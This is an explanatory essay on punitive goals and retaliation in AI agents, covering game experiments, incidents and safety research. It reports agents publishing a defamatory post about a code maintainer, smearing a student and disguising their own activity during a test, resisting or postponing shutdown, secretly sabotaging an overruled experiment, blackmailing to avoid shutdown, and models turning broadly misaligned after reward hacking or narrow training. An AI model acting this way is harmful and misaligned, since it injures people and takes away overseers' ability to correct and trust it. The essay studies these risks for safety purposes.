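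An apology from the defector seemed to help. Without one, Claude's betrayed players cooperated 46% of the time. Compensation didn't seem to help, since pairs of Claude agents in the second experiment returned to mutual cooperation in 3 of 14 trials with it and 9 of 16 without it.

Some of Claude's apparent refusals to forgive may be errors. In one exchange that Ufeoshi and colleagues print, both agents proposed to cooperate by choosing Option A, and both then chose it, but Option A was the option to defect. This appears in the data as mutual defection after an apology, although each agent did what it had promised. An agent with a punitive goal could not have distinguished this from a betrayal by looking at the move alone.

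### Crises and first strikes

Crisis simulations put models under more pressure, though most measure aggression more directly than retaliation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini chose each period between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended at the first attack, so no model could retaliate.

Two-player games ended in an attack 65% of the time, nearly always in the first period. The share rose to 81% with three players and fell to 42.5% when players could exchange messages. Every game ended in an attack when players knew it would last exactly ten periods. The agents often said they were attacking first in case the other side did. A model can therefore start a conflict even when no one has wronged it, and if its victim has a punitive goal, the attack would trigger that goal.

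*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which escalation is measured on a scale up to 1,000, which means all-out nuclear war. Claude's median level of escalation was about 850 with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2's was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Accidents in the simulation could push a move higher than the player had chosen. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because an accident raised a lower choice. A rival that saw only the result would have blamed GPT-5.2 for choosing all-out war.

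### Why the results conflict

Models seem reluctant to punish in group games and quick to retaliate in two-player games, but self-interest could explain both. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing by defecting usually raises a player's own score in that round, whereas in a public goods game the punisher gives up tokens. GPT-4's 90 points and GPT-4o's complete preference for rewards are therefore weak evidence of whether either model wants an offender to suffer. A better test would let a model give up tokens to harm a known cheat in the final round, when it could gain nothing by doing so.

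Anonymity also makes grudges hard to detect in the group games, as it did in many of the experiments with people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents new identifiers every round, and Teo's agents didn't learn who had punished them.

An agent knows only the history its prompt gives it, and this affects how it responds to a defection. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed agents their last five rounds, while some of Ufeoshi and colleagues' prompts described only the latest one. When Mistral's prompt mentioned only that it had cooperated and its partner had defected, all 30 pairs defected. With one earlier round added, 103 of 480 pairs cooperated, nearly always because that earlier round had been cooperative. A longer record can make an agent more forgiving by showing it that a defection was unusual for its partner.

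Small changes in wording can have larger effects than the incentives. Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation by one Qwen model fell by 58 percentage points. Asking another to reason step by step reduced cooperation by 99 points. When Teo called the sanction a "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points", final contributions at one model size ranged from about 6 to 11 tokens, though no label consistently produced the highest contributions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear attack but chose between moves when the researchers presented the decision as a game. A model's refusal to endorse retaliation in conversation is therefore weak evidence about what it would do as an agent.

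Models also change from one generation to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which Teo cites, compared 25 models in 38 games and found that the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative. Unlike Teo's small models, those models tended to defect in the last round of a game with a known end. More capable models may be better at detecting when punishment is no longer useful. They would then be less likely to retaliate pointlessly, but more likely to defect when the other players have no time left to punish them.

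The same model can behave very differently from game to game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents announce their moves before making them. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 62% of them in another. In a public goods game, it broke nearly all of its announcements in the first round but few by the last, and the agents' average trust in one another rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The agents evidently didn't hold the early broken promises against each other for long.

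Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98% of their announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill. They repeatedly announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off than if they had kept their word. If any broken announcement had triggered a punitive goal, these agents would have punished one another throughout the game for choices that helped the group.

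## Retaliation by systems in use

In an experiment, researchers decide what counts as a betrayal and what an agent can do about it, but agents on the open internet don't have those limits. In February 2026, one of them published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, which people download about 130 million times a month. His account of the incident begins with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). AI coding tools had brought a surge of poor contributions to projects like his. The maintainers responded by requiring a human in the loop for any new code, who must be able to show that they understand the change.

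An account named MJ Rathbun then proposed a change meant to make matplotlib faster. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work unsupervised from somebody's computer. Shambaugh closed the proposal, a step he considered routine.

The agent went through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. On 11 February it published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, under a headline with his full name. The post accused him of prejudice against AI, attributed his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple", and used his record to make him look like a hypocrite. The agent made up some of the details. It then linked to the post in the discussion of its rejected code. In a second post, the agent listed its lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

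The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Activity data that Shambaugh analysed on The Shamblog show the account working day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours into this period and the apology before the period ended. It then continued submitting code to other projects.

### "Don't stand down"

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, calling the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement on The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, blog about its work and manage its own schedule, and usually sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The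 operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to act more professionally.

An OpenClaw agent takes its character from a plain-English file named SOUL.md, which it reads at the start of each session. This agent's file included the instructions "Don't stand down", "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and "Push back when necessary." It also described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it had "Don't be an asshole". Nothing in the file mentioned revenge, and Shambaugh found none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. But the agent had to decide when pushing back was necessary and how far to go.

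The agent may have written some of these lines, because OpenClaw's default file invites agents to edit it. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" first appeared. Other lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a human wrote them. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up a combative tone there.

### Whether the agent acted alone

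Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

There is strong evidence that the account was run by an AI agent and not by a person posing as one. It worked through several nights, produced long, researched posts faster than a person could, and wrote in a style quite unlike the operator's. Shambaugh still doesn't rule out a human impostor, partly because nobody had seen an attack like this before. He also cites an early estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

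It is harder to rule out that the operator ordered the attack. One short message during those 59 hours could have produced the same posts at the same speed and in the same style. The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward, and has released no logs that would settle the question. Other evidence suggests that the agent acted on its own. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if an operator were trying to cause trouble, and there was little reason to expect the post to go viral. Shambaugh's 75% is reasonable on this evidence, but the choice between his first two explanations depends heavily on whether one believes the operator.

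### Trigger, target, proportion and ending

The agent retaliated over a rejection. Matplotlib had promised it nothing, so a punitive goal limited to breaches of contract, like the one in DeepMind's Diplomacy agent, would not have activated. The agent was right that it was rejected for being an AI without a human partner. It was wrong about the motive, since the flood of poor contributions explains the policy without any insecurity on Shambaugh's part. The earlier false-accusation calculation dealt with detectors that misjudge whether an offence took place, but a perfect record of events would not have prevented this error about motive.

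The agent targeted the person who had applied the policy, although it was the project's policy. Arguing with the maintainers as a group about their rules would have made more sense.

The agent's response was far out of proportion to losing one contribution. Shambaugh faced a public attack on his character that a future employer, or an employer's AI system, might find and believe. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, roughly a quarter of people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent.

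Retaliating also took very little from the agent, only some computing time, whereas a punisher in the experiments with people typically gave up one token to remove three. When an attack takes almost nothing from the attacker, an agent with a punitive goal will launch it at any positive punishment weight α. A designer who picks a small α to keep retaliation mild would therefore get little protection wherever the agent can do harm at so little loss to itself, as it can with text.

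It is unclear what made the agent stop. The operator's remark about professionalism came after the attack, but the published accounts don't establish whether it led to the apology. In a later comment, the agent wrote that it had received guidance not to waste tokens arguing with maintainers, but it also seemed to identify itself as the person giving the guidance, so Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account then went quiet on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

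Nobody is known to have given this agent a punitive goal, and its behaviour doesn't much suggest one. An agent with a lasting wish to harm Shambaugh would probably not have apologised and moved on to other projects. Shambaugh thinks it was trying to shame him into accepting the code, which would make the attack a means to an end. If the agent did act on its own, a general instruction to be combative and a misreading of Shambaugh's motive were enough to produce retaliation.

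That makes such agents easy to provoke, by accident or on purpose. hadad's *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (2026) considers agents that act against users they judge to be wrongdoers, such as by locking them out of their own systems. An attacker could exploit this by planting a file or sending an email that makes an innocent user look guilty. The victim might then struggle to correct the mistake, because developers train models not to be talked out of a refusal. This scenario is hypothetical, but "Don't stand down" would also make such a mistake hard to correct.

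### An agent that attacked a witness

In July 2026, another agent acted against someone who got in its way, this time during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model with its safety filters off. In one run, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to win over one maintainer.

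Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code would install malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent then used a false account to try to discredit him. According to AISI's description of the incident, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

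Demir's experience resembles Shambaugh's, but the agent's purpose is easier to infer. Demir's warning threatened the agent's task, and discrediting him might have let the task succeed. The agent smeared him because he was in the way, and it would have had no use for the smear if the maintainer had been certain to accept the code anyway.

Supervision also differed. AISI's security monitoring flagged suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped the related tests once they found the malicious code. MJ Rathbun kept running for six days after its attack.

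Conflicting tasks can lead AI agents into something close to a feud even when none of them has wronged another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several Claude agents working on the same code to convert it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. An investigator who saw only the later attacks could easily mistake them for revenge.

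### How often, and why

These incidents don't show how often agents retaliate. One attack per hundred rejected contributions would be far more alarming than one per million, but nobody has counted the rejections. Nobody knows how many attacks have gone unnoticed, either. Shambaugh recognised that the author was an AI agent, understood how OpenClaw worked and had time to spend hours that day drafting a reply, which he published the next day. Another target might have thought an angry human wrote the post, or might never have found it. Nine months later, Matias (2026), a researcher who studies online communities, was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

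The cause is just as hard to establish from a single incident. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so it isn't publicly known which one wrote the attack. The file could have changed before the attack, and the agent might have behaved differently on another day with the same instructions.

Developers can identify the cause of such behaviour more reliably when they control the training. Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to make the models resistant to hostile agents. When it left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A researcher could test MJ Rathbun by running many copies of the agent with and without the line "Don't stand down",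 rejecting their code, and counting the attacks. This would show whether the line affects how often the agent attacks, but not whether it caused this particular attack.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software offers evidence on a much larger scale. Simulated sellers can learn to keep prices high and to cut them after a rival does, though some of this apparent punishment had no deterrent effect. Germany is a good place to look for the same pattern among real sellers because its petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. These reports let researchers study the whole market and let pricing software track rivals' prices.

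AI pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but there is no public record of which stations use it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the paper, explain the method in a summary of the same name. The researchers tracked how many times a day each station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to changes in the oil price, and how it reacted to changes in the local weather. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures had their sharpest break within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

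Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, since a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to any one station's circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing, which suggests that the software weakened competition and did not merely forecast demand better.

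In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40%, while MSI (2024), the Marketing Science Institute's notice for a talk by Ershov, gives 30%. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), has 38% for markets with two stations, or 3.2 euro cents a litre. The draft identified adopters from three measures instead of four, classified 30% of stations as adopters and found an average increase in margins of only 9%. The exact figures evidently depend on how adopters are identified, but the finding that all the rivals have to adopt appears in both versions.

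Some details fit learned punishment. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In the audited simulation, by contrast, forcing a seller to raise its price set off the same reaction as forcing it to undercut. In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets also took about a year to start rising, as they might if the software had to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

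However, a station that wants to keep its customers will also match a rival's cut, and Shell had already introduced a price-matching policy in this market in 2015. Fast matching can deter undercutting even if no one intends to punish it, because the station that cuts first gains few customers before its rival catches up. If competing stations bought the same pricing software, the supplier could also have used data from both to coordinate their prices. The researchers did not see the software's code or know which product each station used, and Clark and Ershov state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms involved.

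One proposal is for competition authorities to test pricing software in simulated markets before sellers use it. A tester could make a rival cut its price once and then return to the old price. Software that lowered its price only to keep its customers should raise it again when the rival does. If it instead kept its price low for a while, giving up profit it could have earned by raising it at once, that would be much better evidence of punishment than anything in the German price data.

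## Whether a punitive goal stays within its intended limits

A test before release can show how pricing software responds to a price cut, but an agent that keeps learning may respond differently a year later. Its designer chose whom it punishes, how severely and for how long, and further learning could change all three. DeepMind's Sanctioning Agent couldn't change in this way, because its networks stayed frozen and its punitive goal was a single formula. In an agent built on a language model, a trained disposition to punish would be stored somewhere in the model's weights, which are billions of learned numbers, so its limits would be hard to inspect.

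### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues define spite as valuing the frustration of others' preferences for its own sake. A spiteful agent may want to harm everyone, a particular group, or only those it believes have wronged it. A punitive goal begins as a wish to harm wrongdoers, but it could widen to include their group or everyone else. Training could also select for spite in four ways without any developer intending it.

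Spite can win concessions because opponents give in more often when they believe an agent will accept heavy losses to hurt them. Training that rewards good deals will therefore favour whatever motive created that belief. The evolutionary argument for revenge is the same, with natural selection in place of training, and both arguments work only if opponents can detect the motive.

Spite can also directly improve an agent's rank. When developers keep only the highest-scoring agent in a group, an agent with 10 points can overtake a rival with 12 by earning 3 more points or by making the rival lose 3. Spite therefore helps the agent even if nobody knows about it. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on their absolute scores instead.

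Models can also learn to be vengeful by imitating people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. AlphaGalileo's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* describes a 2026 study in which researchers gave ChatGPT 4.0, by then an old model, lines from five real arguments over parking spaces. The model became more abusive as the people did. This shows that a model can imitate a quarrel, but not that any aim of doing harm lasts after the quarrel ends.

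Finally, a motive may persist where it no longer serves the purpose that produced it. Macé and colleagues give human revenge as a possible example. They quote a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which found that people base a punishment more on the offence than on what would prevent another one. The review concluded that deterrence may be among the weakest influences on revenge.

A developer who deliberately trains a punitive goal into a network does so for its effect on opponents, but the other three pressures can still act on that goal.

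### Why an agent may defend its grudge

Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because an agent will generally work to keep them, as Omohundro argued, but can drop a tactic as soon as it finds a better one.

In the earlier example, an agent chooses between a 20% chance of winning with the deviator at 30%, and a 17% chance with the deviator at 22%. With a grudge and α = 1, it picks the second option, and without the grudge it would pick the first. Deleting the grudge would therefore raise its chance of winning by three percentage points, which is a gain under its original objective. But under its current objective, the deletion would lower its score from −5 to −10, so it would sacrifice up to five percentage points of its own chance of winning to prevent the deletion.

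Before the breach, the same agent's only goal is to win, so it would defend the switch only if deterrence helped it win. An overseer who wants to remove a punitive goal should therefore expect less resistance before anything has triggered it. The Diplomacy agents couldn't have resisted before or after a breach, because no move in the game affects their code.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain how an agent might accept correction. An agent that is unsure whether it has understood its goal can treat a human's attempt to change that goal as information, while an agent that is certain has no interest in the attempt. If an agent punishes because it thinks its overseers want deterrence, an order to stop is evidence that they don't. If it values the deviator's loss for its own sake, it learns from the order only that the overseers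 are an obstacle to its goal.

It is unclear how firmly training fixes a preference. In what Macé and colleagues call a high path-dependence world, motives that form early develop into a lasting goal. Once the agent understands its training, it earns high reward so that it can pursue that goal later. An early habit of harming defectors could then survive training meant to weaken it. In a low path-dependence world, the final goal depends only on the training objective and the network's built-in tendencies, so later training could remove the habit. Macé and colleagues don't know which description fits real systems. They would abandon this line of work if changes to training turned out to have no predictable effect on the final goal.

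### Punishments that never happen in training

If a threat always works, developers have no chance to see the punishment. Suppose two agents train together on the 200-round prisoner's dilemma, and both learn grim trigger. Each finds that defecting brings permanent retaliation, so both stop defecting. From then on, each earns 600 points per match and neither punishes the other.

Two tit-for-tat players would also earn 600 points each, so training on these scores would not favor the milder rule. The severity of the agents' punishments would then depend on chance events early in training, or on which rule a network learns more easily. Macé and colleagues suggest that an intrinsic preference for punishment might be simpler to learn than how to calculate what deterrence requires. When a breach finally happens after release, the agent may carry out a punishment that training did not moderate.

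They offer this as a toy example, and it assumes that punishment disappears completely. Learning agents usually make some random moves, and each accidental defection gives training a chance to correct an overreaction. But this correction weakens as breaches become rarer. If harsh punishment lowers the punisher's score by 100 points more than mild punishment, and a breach happens once in 10,000 matches, harshness lowers the average score by only 0.01 points out of 600. Ordinary variation between matches could easily hide a difference that small. Dasgupta and Musolesi suspected that a similar shortage of examples was why some of their agents never learned to stop punishing cooperators.

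Developers could stage breaches much more often than they would occur in real use and penalise excessive responses. To do this, Macé and colleagues propose searching for inputs that provoke conflict. But they want agents to punish sometimes, so someone must first work out how to distinguish spite from reasonable punishment, and they say researchers still need to develop good tests for that.

### When an overseer sets off the trigger

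A person who corrects, retrains or shuts down a retaliatory agent can meet the agent's definition of a wrongdoer. If the agent retaliates against broken agreements, that includes an overseer who gave it until Friday and stops it on Wednesday. If it retaliates against harm to its objective, as in Tang and colleagues' method, almost any shutdown qualifies. An overseer who stops a punishment also helps its target, so an agent that punishes its target's allies might start punishing the overseer.

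The designer can exempt overseers from retaliation, but the agent then has to recognise them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to requests to stop. Six different requests were inserted at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks or sessions, giving 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a request's digital signature before deciding whether to stop. They failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in 3.6% on another set, Terminal-Bench 2, and in 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

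Being able to check the signature made a large difference. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2. For the last column, the researchers hid an unauthorised stop request in a file or query result, and the models could not check it.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, no check | Obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
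| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without the check, models that reliably obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey the hidden ones. This problem would be worse for a punitive agent, because the party it is punishing has a motive to forge an order to stop. If the agent can't verify orders, it may obey a forged one or mistake a genuine one for a forgery.

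The published percentages imply that in about one test in 200, a model verified that a shutdown request was genuine and still didn't stop. Some of the recorded failures were probably harmless, since the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In other cases, the model postponed stopping to finish its work. For example, Kimi K3 postponed a verified shutdown because it had completed a fix but not submitted it. An agent halfway through a punishment might give the same reason for postponing.

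*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports much higher rates from an experiment with a different design. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told not to. According to a project report published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, researchers at Google DeepMind responded to earlier findings of this kind by arguing that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did. If so, clearer instructions might be enough to stop an ordinary agent from resisting shutdown, but they wouldn't remove a punitive agent's reason to keep going.

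Agents can also act against a supervisor who overrules them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simulated AI laboratory where the project lead had overruled the agent's ethical objection to an experiment and restricted what it could post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The other eleven models hid their interference in only one of 220 runs, but many openly blocked or altered the experiment without permission. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs.

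These rates may overstate the danger, because Lynch and colleagues searched for a scenario that would produce such failures and refined it using some of the same models. Twelve of Gemini's runs also included a statement that it might be in a test. The agents acted to stop the experiment, not to hurt the project lead. In the researchers' 2025 tests, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, but Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests.

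### Harm that spreads to other targets

An agent trained to harm wrongdoers may also harm other people. In the most closely related experiments, researchers trained models to do one harmful thing and looked for changes in the models' other behavior, but they didn't test retaliation.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When asked questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as suggesting that a woman unhappy with her husband hire a hitman, while the original model never gave misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models, so the problem seems to get worse as models become more capable.

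The flaws could have done real damage, but training a model to cheat even in harmless ways can have a similar effect. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), as summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to exploit loopholes in the grading of small tasks such as writing poems. After this training, GPT-4.1 evaded shutdown and fantasised about becoming a dictator.

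Betley and colleagues found that the same insecure code didn't make the model broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching. They concluded that the intent behind the training examples may matter more than their content. Punishing a cheat also comes with a justification, so a developer might hope that training a model to do it wouldn't make the model broadly misaligned either.

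In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that. They retested models trained on the teaching examples, wrapping each question in a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the note and almost never without it. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%. A model trained to punish cheats might similarly behave well until a conversation turned to fairness or blame, but nobody has tested this.

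*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why harm spreads. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Training on harmful answers could then favour a crueller character, along with that character's other traits. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes a similar view in its *Model Persona Research Agenda* and plans to study how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in models. If this account is right, the effect of training a model on examples of punishment depends on whether they sound more like a fair judge or a bully.

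Some evidence suggests that training a model on one trait can strengthen related ones. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained seven models on extreme answers to personality questionnaires. Training on just 36 items measuring Machiavellianism, a manipulative and cynical outlook, raised the models' approval of plainly unjustified harm from 22% to 54%. Models trained on narcissism or psychopathy also scored highest on Machiavellianism, even though they had been trained on a different trait. However, these results come from questionnaires and short dilemmas, and the study did not measure vengefulness separately.

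*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) suggests that one trait can also strengthen without another. When its experiment strengthened three antisocial features inside a running model, the model approved of harmful acts about 50% of the time instead of 20%, but it became no more deceptive. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment also spreads unevenly from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before training helped to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer could use such predictions to decide which bystanders to include in tests.

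The closest example from a developer's own training is the business simulation that Anderson reported, where training against hostile agents seems to have helped make Claude models threaten rivals. That spread disappeared once Anthropic left the training out, so it was at least avoidable.

### Triggers that tests can miss

A punitive goal is inactive until someone breaks an agreement, so a model that has one may pass ordinary safety tests. Hubinger and others at Anthropic studied this kind of problem in 2024 by deliberately building deceptive models. Lulla and colleagues describe how the researchers tested a range of safety techniques on these "sleeper agents". Some of the conditional behaviour survived safety training.

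Later work shows that a model can acquire a hidden trigger by accident. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. That question had nothing to do with recipes.

The researchers also tried to repair a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by giving it 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then looked aligned in standard tests, but when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code, 0.41% of them were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that cue. The repair removed most of the problem, but at that rate an agent that handles a million such requests would still misbehave about 4,000 times.

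Random testing is a poor way to find such cues. If a cue appears in one conversation in 10,000, a tester who samples 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it.

The designer of a punitive goal knows what should trigger it and can test this by staging betrayals, but finding out what else triggers it is harder. Dubiński and colleagues studied inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes an unwanted behaviour seem expected, then remove the instruction before release. In one experiment, the instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The unwanted behaviour mostly disappeared without the instruction, but it returned in many of the trained models when they were given loosely similar instructions, and even when they were told never to adopt an unexpected character. A punitive goal trained to respond to betrayal might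 likewise be triggered by a promise not to betray.

Developers may be able to narrow such triggers. Center on Long-Term Risk lists a 2026 method, *Stratified Inoculation Prompting*, that trains a model on safe examples under many ordinary prompts. With this method, unwanted behaviour under prompts similar to the inoculation prompt fell to the level seen in a model trained on clean data.

Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a staged betrayal as a test. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise a test built from a real developer's session than one built from a standard benchmark. Testers could therefore insert broken promises into recordings of ordinary work.

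### Keeping the switch in outside code

Many of these hazards arise only if the punitive goal is in the model's weights. A designer can keep it in ordinary software instead, as DeepMind did, and have a program return α to zero after 30 days. Engineers can read that program and change it without retraining the model. The punitive goal is also unlikely to spread through the model if nobody trains it to punish.

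Even with a fixed end date, the agent has a reason to resist. If it can plan ahead, it would know that its goal was about to change, and it would see the change as a loss by the standard of its current goal. It might try to move the date, or do as much lasting damage as possible by day 29. The program therefore has to limit the damage as well as the duration, and the agent must not be able to edit the program. OpenClaw's default setup, by contrast, invited MJ Rathbun to edit the file that defined its character.

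Training could also put punitive behaviour back into the weights. If a developer trains the next model on records of the agent's work, that model may learn to retaliate from the examples, and neither the switch nor its end date would limit the learned behaviour.

A language model also reads its own history, so it may continue a quarrel after α has returned to zero. In an experiment in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds. On all 15 models tested, the agent's stated attachment to its group was still reversed three neutral rounds after the mistreatment ended.

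Some of the mistreated agents then received an apology, got their lost points back, or saw the rest of their group publicly reprimand the offenders. One model's favouritism towards its own group eventually scored 2.3 with no intervention, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. The experiment measured loyalty, not willingness to give something up for revenge. But it suggests that resetting a number in outside code may not be enough, and that the agent's record should also show that someone has dealt with the offence.

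### What an agent might lose without spite

Designers could avoid all these problems by leaving the punitive goal out. The usual objection is that an agent known never to punish invites exploitation. Macé and colleagues accept that rivals might offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, because rivals may not know what shapes the AI's preferences or may already have committed to a strategy. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

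Their first reason also weakens the case for building a punitive goal. If rivals can't tell how spiteful an agent is, its spite won't deter them, and the designer gains nothing by adding it. Removing spite that rivals can detect, however, may weaken deterrence. Developers should therefore find out how much rivals know about an agent's motives before deciding whether to leave spite out.

Macé and colleagues add that reducing spite will probably matter most where developers have failed to give an AI the goals they intended. Exploitation by rivals is then less of a concern, since the AI isn't serving human interests anyway. This reasoning doesn't help a company whose agent works as intended and is losing money to cheats.

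Such a company could still have its agent refuse to deal with cheats, or punish them only when doing so is likely to improve their behaviour. For encounters that won't be repeated, Macé and colleagues mention updateless punishment. An updateless agent carries out a punishment because committing to it in advance would have been the best policy, not because it values the harm. They think training an agent to do this may be difficult, especially when developers have little control over what it learns.

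Training an agent not to be spiteful could also have unforeseen side effects, some of which might be welcome. When Lulla and colleagues trained models on the opposite questionnaire answers, average scores for all three dark traits fell, from 2.73 to 1.89 on a five-point scale. But an agent that has learned never to retaliate might also stop reporting cheats, or give in to threats it should resist. The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda warns that naive training for good behaviour could make bad behaviour harder to detect. Inoculation prompting has already produced new triggers for the traits it was meant to suppress.

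This objection applies equally to adding a punitive goal, which could also have unforeseen effects. A developer who trains an agent to be more or less punitive could test it against the same known cheat before and after the training. The comparison would show whether the agent still refuses to deal with the cheat, reports the breach, and stops when an overseer tells it to.
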